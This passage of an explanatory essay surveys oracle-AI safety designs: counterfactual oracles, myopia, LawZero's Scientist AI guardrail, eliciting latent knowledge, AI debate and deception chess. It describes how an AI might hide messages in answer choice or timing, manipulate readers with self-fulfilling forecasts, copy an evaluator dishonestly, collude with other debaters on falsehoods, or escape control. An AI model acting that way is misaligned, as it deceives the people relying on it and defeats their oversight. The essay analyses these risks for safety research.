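This arrangement has two weaknesses. If the oracle supplies no valid route, people can't tell whether none exists or whether the oracle failed or refused to give one. And if people see the route, the oracle can hide a message in its choice of route, up to ten bits when 1,024 routes are short enough. A cautious designer would therefore send the route to a checking program that tells people only "yes", but then the delivery company would learn that a short route exists without learning the route itself.

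The company could recover the route by asking more questions, such as "Is there a short enough route that goes to Ashford first?" It would ask about each town in alphabetical order until it got a "yes", then do the same for the second stop. If the oracle always does its best, the company's questions alone determine the route. If the oracle can refuse, it can answer "no" for Ashford even when a good route starts there, and so steer the company to one that starts somewhere else.

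### Alice, Bob and the thermite

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue that takes this kind of restriction to an extreme. Alice thinks question-answering AI is obviously safer than the alternatives, and Bob keeps finding problems. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that it could send extra information through the timing of its answers. If it can say "yes" or "no" in any of 60 seconds, it has 120 possible messages, so Alice has to control the timing as well.

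She then proposes asking the oracle which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that if she got the oracle's goals wrong, even a one-bit answer could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

Alice finally proposes not asking the AI about the world at all. People would choose theorems in advance, the AI would write proofs, and a verifier would output 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says it is "now useless".

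Bob means that the machine is useless for preventing an AI catastrophe. Alice points out that it could take mathematics further than people could in 200 years, for instance by telling them whether the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) has a proof. Bob, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), says his colleagues spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. He thinks that if people had always had the machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his colleagues' field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

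When Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, Bob withdraws his approval. An AI that could outline a design for another AI and prove something about it might hide a trap in the design. It would again have a wide choice of messages, which the restrictions were meant to prevent.

A later LessWrong post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, disputes the claim that such a machine would be useless. But in the comments, its author estimated that only two or three of the suggestions were practical with systems built before AI transforms everything. A critic expected that nobody could state some of the others formally without help from a strongly superhuman intelligence.

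### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Alice's claim about mathematics has looked stronger since 2026. Every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, had a Lean proof. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

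This time only about 42% of the main results had machine-checked proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others.

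Lean would reject a proof with a mistake like that. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but was concerned about the majority that had not been verified.

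OpenAI's model differs from the machine that Alice and Bob agreed on because people read what it writes. Lean checks only the theorem, so the surrounding pages could contain anything. The model may also have posed some of the problems itself, which Bob refused to allow. Several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of those questions. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked whether it did.

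But mathematicians have a good reason to read the manuscripts, because they want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the method elsewhere. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians would have learned even less from a verifier that outputs only 1, since an answer that includes the method has to be much longer than one bit.

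### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as formally stated. A person or program must first translate the original question into formal language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is faithful.

The translation can go wrong in small ways. If a Lean user declares numbers as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because the natural numbers don't include −2. A user who forgets this may state a theorem that looks right but means something else. A theorem can also start from assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from such assumptions, so even a valid proof of the theorem is worthless.

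The risk is greater when the AI translates the problem itself. Researchers give AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). An AI with a stake in the result could choose an easier or more convenient theorem than the one people wanted. A person who knows Lean can catch this by reading the translated statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

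Reading the statement is harder when the theorem concerns the physical world. Suppose the river town buys software for a floodgate, with a proof that the gate will open whenever the gauge reads above six metres. Even if the proof is flawless, the gate will stay shut while the town floods if the gauge jams at five metres. The council could ask for a stronger theorem that covers a jammed gauge, but only if someone thought of that fault beforehand.

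## Removing the system's stake in what its answer causes

Short lists and proof checkers limit what a system can do if it has a reason to steer people. Researchers have also tried to remove that reason, which would let people ask broader questions and read longer answers.

### A score for answers that nobody reads

An oracle can't benefit from its readers' reactions if its operators switch it off before anyone reads its answer. But then it has no reason to give a good answer either. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside their low-bandwidth design, solves this by scoring a few answers that nobody will ever read:

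1. People ask about something a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. Call its eventual value F.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a computer records it without showing it to anyone.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer permanently. The chance of this is small, say 1 in 1,000.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down, and only then read what it wrote.
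5. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the real value of F and pays the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The oracle earns the most by reporting the value it expects F to have on average *if nobody reads the answer*.

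The bank forecaster, which preferred announcing a 98% chance of a run to an equally accurate 10%, shows why steering earns nothing here. Suppose that depositors who hear no forecast at all have a 5% chance of starting a run. A counterfactual oracle that announces a probability p then expects a penalty of

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × [(p − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95]

Announcing 98% would still cause a run if depositors heard it, but the oracle gets no reward when they hear its answer. It can earn a reward only in the one case in 1,000 when they don't. It therefore does best by reporting 5%, and depositors who read that will stay calm. For the same reason, the oracle would get no reward for an answer that persuaded people to release it.

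This works only if the oracle can't influence the draw or fool the automatic scorer. If the scoring rule only deducts points, an oracle that could influence the draw would try to avoid being scored.

### What the hidden answers cost

Scores are rare. If the river town asked one question a day and hid one answer in 1,000, it would wait about 2.7 years on average for each score, and it would have a 37% chance of getting none from its first 1,000 questions. Collecting 500 scores would take about 1,370 years. A service that answered a million questions a day would get about 1,000 scores a day, though each would arrive only after the outcome was known. The town could instead hide one answer in ten, but then it would lose a tenth of the answers it wanted.

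When the draw hides an answer, people also have to go without a substitute. If they ask another oracle instead, the first oracle may expect this, and its answer will then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A town waiting for a flood forecast would find this rule hard to follow.

The automatic system must be able to score the answer to each question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the question "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward for a correct answer.

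Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle can mislead its readers, because it predicts what would happen if they never saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. The companies' profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. When people saw one, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast profit. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

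The network learned to predict a profit of 6 for a company that would earn 6 if no prediction were published. Publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate, because it would have produced a profit of 10.5, but the network was not trained to find it.

Sometimes people want this kind of answer. A town deciding whether to raise its levee may ask how much damage a flood would do if the oracle gave no warning. But as people come to rely on the oracle, its predictions differ more from what actually happens. Suppose the town's floodgate operators use its forecast every morning to keep the river at four metres, and without a forecast they would let it reach five. The oracle will then predict five metres every day and be wrong nearly every time, because it is predicting the river level the operators would allow without its forecast.

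### Supervised learning on random questions

Wei Dai (2019) pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the procedure is a form of supervised learning, a standard machine learning method in which a program answers questions and a training procedure adjusts it towards the correct answers. "Online" means that this continues while people use the program. Hiding an answer means picking that question at random for training, so the program learns only from answers that nobody reads.

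Wei Dai noted that Paul Christiano had described the same idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, applied to AI that imitates people. Christiano stressed that any case may become a training case, and that this is decided after the system has answered. The system therefore can't give careful answers in training and careless or manipulative ones in use. Drawing the training cases from current questions also keeps them relevant as the world changes, unlike a fixed collection of old questions.

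### When several oracles answer

Hiding one oracle's answer does little good if another oracle answers the same question in public. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast but people will see its rival's.

Suppose one of the fictional companies would earn 6 without a forecast, and either oracle's published forecast affects its profit in the way described above. If one oracle predicts 6, the other expects a profit of 7.8. The first then expects 8.88, the second 9.53, and so on until both reach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that hiding the answers was supposed to prevent. This is harmless here, but two oracles forecasting a bank run could settle on 98% in the same way.

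The companies could agree to use the same random draw, so that both answers disappear together. This would require competitors to cooperate and every other capable forecaster to join in.

Another option is to have the oracle describe a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want answers and would probably build another oracle. Rubi and Johannes therefore consider a world in which nobody can build one, and find two problems. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world, because no random draw can produce one to score its answers against. Such a world would also be so different from ours that some forecasts about it would be of little use.

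One proposal is to have the oracle predict what would happen if people read a very simple oracle's forecast instead of its own. The simple oracle would always publish the same probabilities. This scenario is close to the real world, and the real oracle's answer can't affect the outcome it predicts, provided it doesn't influence the choice of replacement.

### Competing forecasters

Rubi Hudson later used competition to remove the incentive to steer, in the scheme from *Joint Scoring Rules* whose payments add up to zero. The algebra shows why this helps. If the forecasters report p₁ and p₂ and the event's real probability is q, the first one's average payment under Brier's rule is

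[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable disasters attractive to a single forecaster, cancels out. A developer could train two copies of one system this way. The copies couldn't both gain by colluding, since their rewards always sum to zero.

Hudson's result concerns a client who uses forecasts to choose between options, and it doesn't carry over directly to forecasts that influence how a crowd behaves. Suppose two forecasters both announce a 10% chance of a bank run, and depositors respond to the average. If one forecaster switches to 98%, the average rises to 54% and the depositors panic and cause a run. The other forecaster is then badly wrong, and the one who switched earns 0.88², or about 0.77. Neither forecaster prefers predictable outcomes any more, but each can gain by making the other's forecast wrong.

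### What a trained oracle might aim for

All these schemes specify what a system is rewarded for, but training doesn't guarantee that the system will aim for that reward and nothing else. Readers of Wei Dai's post raised this worry about the counterfactual oracle. One thought it would take "a rather unnatural kind of agent" to care only about the current question, and only in the unlikely event that nobody reads the answer.

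Rubi and Johannes analysed the problem for an oracle trained on historical data. They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. Because an oracle's reports can't change the past, historical data can't distinguish a blind oracle from several others that would behave very differently in use:

| What the oracle learned to aim for | What it might do once people act on its answers |
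|---|---|
| An accurate answer to this question | Choose a forecast that makes itself true |
| The most accuracy in total, over all its answers | Steer people towards asking many easy questions |
| The least error in total, over all its answers | Steer people towards asking fewer questions |
| Forecasts that prove accurate in hindsight | Use later opportunities to make earlier forecasts come true |
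| A report of the probabilities it has worked out | Report them, without preferring any outcome |

An oracle that considers only its current question is called "myopic". Myopia rules out schemes that depend on later questions, and Rubi and Johannes think it is probably necessary for safety and may be nearly sufficient. They also think training may usually produce myopic oracles, since nothing in the historical data rewards planning ahead. But they know of no way to make myopia more likely, and current methods can't confirm that an oracle is myopic. One commenter warned that later training on people's ratings can undo myopia.

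Myopia might also fail because of how the oracle reasons about its choices. Suppose people run a new copy of the same oracle each day. If today's copy considers only what its answer will cause, and aims only to score well today, it has no reason to help tomorrow's copy. But it might reason that all the copies run the same program and will therefore make the same choice. It could then make today's forecast slightly worse to make the world easier for tomorrow's copy to predict, expecting that yesterday's copy did the same for it. Philosophers call the first way of choosing causal decision theory, and the second is a form of acausal reasoning. A clever oracle that reasons acausally would give the same answers in training as one that follows causal decision theory.

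### An oracle that doesn't model its own effects

An oracle that never predicts the effects of its answers can't choose answers for those effects. Steven Byrnes proposed a design along these lines in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he marked as preliminary brainstorming. The system would use data, perhaps everything on the internet, to build a model of the world that contains no concept of "me". He argued that it would be safe to run and could still invent new technology.

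An oracle of this general type, if asked about a cure for Alzheimer's disease, would search its model for a fixed number of steps and print its best guess. It would not predict what readers would do with the guess. Deliberately deceiving someone requires predicting how they will respond, so this oracle couldn't deliberately deceive its readers.

Nobody has shown how to build a system that is unaware of itself. A critic said so at the time and doubted that the methods Byrnes suggested would work. The system would have to read about computers, AI and oracles without connecting them to itself. Rubi and Johannes expect this to be hard to ensure, because the system might infer its own existence even from the fact that machines can make predictions.

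A system can also manipulate people without predicting their reactions. If it was trained on advertisements and political speeches, it could reproduce persuasive writing because that is how such texts continue. An oracle that only imitates people may therefore pick up their habits of persuasion, regardless of what it knows about itself.

### Turning claims into facts about who made them

The Scientist AI, which Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to address imitation as well as rewards. LawZero, the Canadian nonprofit where he is scientific director, is now developing it.

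The group's March 2026 overview, subtitled *Safe by Design, by Not Desiring*, divides agency into the actions available to a system, its preferences about the world, and its intelligence. Fornasiere and colleagues want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. They use "preference" broadly enough that a program that sorts pictures into two classes has one if its training counts mistakes on one class twice as much as mistakes on the other.

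The first step, which the group calls contextualization, is to change the training data. A computer would turn each source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, computation results and proven statements become factual records. Nearly everything else, like the web pages where people claim that the Earth is flat, becomes a record of who said what, where and when. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a certain person said hello.

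The predictor then has to explain why people said what they did. Whenever a record contains a claim, the training procedure must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. Suppose three engineers have written that the river town's levee is unsafe. The predictor starts with even odds, and expects an engineer to write this with probability 0.9 if the levee is unsafe and 0.2 if it is sound. If the three inspected the levee independently, the probability that it is unsafe is

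0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.99

If two of them repeated the first one's report, the probability is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. Details about who wrote what, and when, help the predictor tell these cases apart. A model trained only to continue text could learn to write "the levee is unsafe" in both cases.

People would then ask for the probability of the factual statement "The levee is unsafe", rather than the probability that an engineer would say so. This works only if the predictor learns that the two forms mean different things, even on subjects where its training data consist almost entirely of claims.

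### What LawZero wants to train

The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is a neural network that starts training from random settings instead of from an existing language model. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns a probability that y is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of hypotheses and updating on all the records. The training penalty is zero only if the predictor matches this posterior on every question.

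The predictor can answer immediately or with help from a second component, the "explainer", which proposes statements to consider, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates how probable each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer need not be trustworthy, because a neutral predictor checks its proposals.

The central rule is that training must never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its developers may not choose between versions by how well each worked out after release. They can add what happened after release to the records for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers.

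The paper gives this rule a mathematical form, called consequence invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely at the outset and differ only in their labels, swapping the labels must make no difference to training. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's announcements influence the direction. The rule excludes a predictor that pulls the number towards 5 from both sides, because that predictor favours 5 over its mirror image, −5. But it allows a predictor that pulls the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges that the rule therefore excludes only some preferences.

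The Scientist AI can still predict the effects of its own forecasts. People can ask, "If you announced 10%, how likely would a bank run be?" and then ask the same about 98%. Separate code, which people can inspect, chooses which forecast to publish. This moves the choice out of the network, but somebody still has to write the rule for making it.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the rule could ignore consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". This could ruin the bank. If calm depositors had a 1% chance of starting a run, the two accurate forecasts would be 1% and 98%, and the rule would publish 98% because it is less certain. The later paper also allows the code to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which seems much better but requires the developers to define harm.

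### The argument for accuracy

The paper argues separately for the predictor's accuracy and its safety. The argument for accuracy is that true facts are usually the best explanation for what people say. A single fact about a chemical can explain measurements, textbook entries and remarks in many languages, while a theory based on each speaker's reasons for saying it would need a separate explanation for every speaker. The predictor should also become less likely to be overconfident as training continues. The paper counts it as overconfident if, for example, it assigns a probability above 95% to a statement that the ideal reasoner would put below 90%.

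The proof of this last claim is short because it assumes that the predictor keeps getting closer to the ideal on the questions people ask. The argument also assumes that factual explanations will dominate, that the predictor will interpret statements as people mean them, and that the data contain enough information about how the world works. Bengio's group presents the first two of these as premises to be tested.

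Even the ideal reasoner can be wrong. If no record mentions the old tannery, an honest predictor may predict no danger from digging through its yard. The guarantee also doesn't cover the Scientist AI's answers to moral questions. The records can show that somebody called torture wrong, but the paper doesn't claim that those answers will converge on moral truth.

### The argument for safety

The safety argument starts with a definition of a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor itself acts as a guardrail by estimating how much the release would raise the probability of that event compared with withholding the answer. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

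A predictor is dangerous, on the paper's definition, if its use would raise the odds of the harmful event beyond a chosen limit despite the guardrail. To get a difficult plan past the guardrail, it would have to underestimate the risk of many answers in a coordinated way. The paper argues that very few possible predictors make that particular pattern of mistakes, and that training gives the predictor no push towards it. The result is a bound:

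probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training penalty. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

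The proof takes only a few lines, so its result depends almost entirely on the two numbers, neither of which anyone can calculate. The paper illustrates the scale with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns. If each mistake independently had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

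The paper calls these figures illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument is much weaker without independence. A predictor that mistook politeness for good mental health might misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one error. If one predictor in 100 had this misunderstanding, R would be at least 0.01. The paper answers that a systematic misunderstanding would conflict with other evidence, and training would penalise it. That is plausible for subjects with plenty of data, but less so for a new kind of harm.

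Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail releases any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by less than 10%. A hundred answers that each raised the odds by 9% would together multiply them by about 5,500, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 would become about 36%. The theorem's definition of danger covers the whole series of answers, but the guardrail checks them one at a time. Bengio's group says that even with an ideal predictor, developers would have to establish separately that the guardrail keeps the total risk low enough.

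The guardrail also treats not answering as the safe choice. That is reasonable for a question about making a virus, but not for a flood warning that a town needs. According to the paper, cases like the flood warning need a separate analysis.

Finally, people have to define the harmful event. According to the paper, defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". The paper argues that the definition can be imperfect here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and training never rewards the predictor for avoiding the event. This is an advantage over an advisor that searches for plans with the best score, but an answer that causes harm outside the definition will still pass the guardrail.

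### Untested parts and the pressure to compete

Neither of the two 2026 papers reports an experiment. Bengio's group proposes several, including asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking whether the answers stay the same under translation and paraphrase. Researchers could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar penalties. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

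Parts of the method are also unfinished. The safety paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the training data but gives no algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to "what if you announced this?" remains an open problem. A network might still represent things internally that its stated reasons leave out, a problem the safety paper claims to address only in part.

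LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument supports only the narrower claim that the same training objective should favour both. A guardrail that withholds answers and a ban on learning from results still make the system less useful.

That ban may be the hardest part of the design to maintain. A company that sells predictions will notice which versions its customers renew and which ones embarrass it. If it keeps the popular versions and drops the unpopular ones, it is selecting predictors by the effects of their answers, even if the training code never uses that information. Over several generations, this could bring back the tendency to please users that the design was meant to exclude.

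Rivals could also build agents, which can run experiments, gather information and adapt. The safety paper argues that the Scientist AI can do these things too if the agency is in separate code that people can audit. LawZero says it is now working on such extensions.

### The predictor inside an agent

The safety paper states that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. They also don't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes that follow no pattern, or several predictors working together. An agent could use the predictor as a guardrail, which LawZero recommends for monitoring other companies' AI, or to decide what to do.

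In one exchange, a participant thought that connecting an oracle to the world in a loop could produce dangerous agency, and was much less worried about asking it for a plan. The river town could easily build such a loop with a short program that lists every possible floodgate setting, asks the predictor for the cost and the flood damage in town under each, and carries out the cheapest. The predictor would have no stake in the result and would answer every question honestly. The program would still flood the village across the river if that was the cheapest way to keep the town dry, unless somebody had included the village in the definition of harm.

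## Judging the content of an answer before relying on it

The council could save the village by having someone read the recommended floodgate setting before the program moves the gate. That reader would have to judge whether the answer is honest, meaning it reports what the system believes, and whether it is safe to release. An accurate recipe for a poison is honest but unsafe to release. A false assurance that the levee is sound could drown people, yet it would pass any filter for dangerous content.

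### Training a system to report what it believes

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called "eliciting latent knowledge". Developers want a capable system to report what it believes, even about things they can't observe. They train it by grading its answers, so it may learn to say whatever the grader would accept.

Suppose developers train a system to classify computer programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer marks its answers. She is right about every program in the training set, so the system would get full marks whether it learned to report if a program is correct or to predict if she would think so. If someone then gives it a program with a bug too subtle for her to find, a system that reports its own belief will label the program faulty, while one that predicts her opinion will label it correct.

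Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is true. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if the system considers no other answer more probable:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible answer y′

P is the system's own probability, which may be wrong. An answer can therefore be honest but not truthful, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time and repeats one of his mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same once a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer.

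Whether rewarding true answers trains honesty depends on the engineer who marks them. Suppose she always overlooks a certain timing bug, which 20 of the 1,000 training programs contain. An honest system gets 980 marks, and a system that copies her opinion gets 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that gets the best possible score in every situation, will be dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage because a system can't predict them, so honesty may still earn the highest score.

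Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not distinguish between systems that perform perfectly in training may produce one that copies the evaluator. So no method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty.

The theorem gives no probability for this outcome. Training might usually produce honest systems if honesty is the simpler behavior, as Rubi and Johannes suggested for oracles trained on historical data. But a system trained on a great deal of human writing has learned a lot about what people believe, so copying the evaluator may be simple too.

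The problem is also harder in practice than in the mathematics. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes a system that thinks in concepts people don't have. Some of their results, including the one about predictable mistakes, also assume that an answer affects only the system's score, whereas an oracle's answers affect much more.

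The main theorem doesn't apply to training methods that use more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, though they don't offer a solution. Developers can also find ways to observe more, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. However, no instrument will make every important fact observable.

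Proper scoring rules don't remove the difficulty, because a language model gets no reward for its answers after training. Its developers need it to have learned to answer honestly even without a reward.

### Letting two systems argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. Each tries to win, and the judge has to settle only the points they disagree on.

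Suppose one system adds up 1,024 items and estimates that the town's channel will cost $2.0 million. Its opponent claims that one item is wrong and says which half of the list contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single item, such as the price of a pump, which the judge can look up. She can then reject a false total even though she couldn't have checked the whole estimate.

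Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can have many arguments to choose from even when the verdict is correct. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It also has a hidden aim, to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it selects evidence that suggests this. The judge reaches the right verdict but also picks up a message that nobody asked for.

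They analyse a debate about a long computation. At each step, one system reports the probability that the next bit will be 1, and a cross-examiner can stop the debate to challenge a report. Honest estimates contain small errors, so the cross-examiner has to tolerate small discrepancies. The debater can use this tolerance to shift every report slightly up if the hidden claim is true and slightly down if it is false. The amount of information this reveals is at least proportional to

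h × min(1, Δ²T)

Here h is the uncertainty about the hidden claim in bits, Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps. If Δ is small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. The theorem requires Δ to be below 1/2,400 even in its most permissive case. Ignoring constant factors, Δ²T would then reach 1 only after nearly six million steps. Nobody could argue in words for that long, but a computation can easily have millions of steps.

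Holland and colleagues suggest letting the cross-examiner also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a persistent shift doesn't, so averaging over W steps reveals shifts about √W times smaller than a single report would. In their theorem, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater that uses a detectable shift wins less than 1%. The check gives the judge more work and covers only this strategy.

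Their formula measures how much a transcript reveals, not whether it misleads anyone. A true hint about maintenance might be useful to the bridge's owner, but the debater chooses the hint, and rewarding correct verdicts doesn't affect that choice.

Adding debaters doesn't necessarily help. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) considers systems that all know which of two answers is true. They commit to an answer one after another and then present evidence. Each mainly wants the human to pick its answer and itself as the winner, but slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The truth is slightly easier to support. Under these assumptions, the systems all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if the number is odd.

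With two systems, neither gains by lying, because if they disagree, the true answer wins on slightly stronger evidence. With three, whichever answer two of them give will win. If the first two disagree, the third has the same chance of being the winner whichever side it joins, so it joins the liar because it is slightly malicious. The second system can foresee this and would lie even if the first told the truth. The first therefore lies too, and the human gets a unanimous false answer without any debate.

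Sornwanee proves that the result reverses if the systems slightly prefer the human to be right but the truth is slightly harder to support. An odd number of systems then tells the truth and an even number lies, so an even number isn't a safe choice in general. The model also assumes that the debaters are perfectly rational and that the human ignores how they selected their evidence. Still, it shows that competition can lead systems to agree on a falsehood, so their agreement is weak evidence when they share an incentive to lie.

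### Chess advisors who may want you to lose

All these schemes leave the final judgement to a person, who may know far less than the systems she is judging. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying this problem with chess, where machines already play far better than people.

A player would receive advice from an oracle that is trying to make her either win or lose. She would know the probability of each but not which one she had. Hostile oracles would be common enough that following all the advice would be worse than ignoring it. The question is whether she could still benefit from the advice.

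A hostile oracle has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, since an obvious blunder would give it away. A friendly oracle can't always suggest the best move, because that move sometimes looks strange and a hostile oracle could defend a bad move with the same arguments. The friendly oracle may have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player can understand.

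Miller and colleagues proposed training programs to play all the roles first, then letting people take the player's place. One measurement would be the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which the player stops ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be a worse sign for future oracles than one of 20%. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice and could then change only to a move the oracle had proposed, which would show whether the advice made a difference.

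*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game from a later, informal version with human advisors. A fairly weak player faced a computer with the help of three stronger players. He knew that two of them were lying, but not which two. He won, yet afterwards he gave a 70% probability that a particular liar was the honest advisor.

The chess player concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisors. According to his comments in *Deception Chess*, the advisors suggested many moves that he wouldn't have considered but could recognise as good. He also avoided positions that looked risky, even when most of the advisors recommended them.

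Luck also helped the player. One liar gave good advice for most of the game to gain his trust, but the computer collapsed before the liar could exploit it. The same liar once invented a danger to the player's queen to talk him out of what seemed the best move. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie probably saved him from a serious blunder.

The next game went worse. The player was new to chess, struggled with the notation, and was running out of time, and his three advisors were much stronger than he was. One advisor told him to capture a rook, which the honest advisor called a horrible blunder. He captured it at once and lost, although he said afterwards that he had been sure the advisor who suggested it was lying.

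Zane organised only these two games, so they can't establish how well people judge hidden opponents. The advisors were also human and, by their own account, not very good at deception. Still, the first player won without knowing whom to trust, and the second lost despite identifying a liar. The ability to judge moves seems to have mattered more than the ability to judge advisors, and judging moves probably gets harder as the gap in skill grows.

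### Rewarding safe answers

An answer can be honest and still be unsafe to release. For years, OpenAI trained its models to judge safety mainly from the request, answering harmless requests in full and refusing harmful ones. This works poorly for "dual-use" requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, because a virologist and a terrorist may ask the same question.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. It judges the answer. The model's reward in training is

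reward = h × s

The safety score s and the helpfulness score h are both between 0 and 1, and s is lower for more severe breaches of OpenAI's content policy. A full answer to a risky question might have h = 1 but s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would get 0.1, and a refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the policy allows.

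The request still matters. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a refusal, even if the information itself is harmless.

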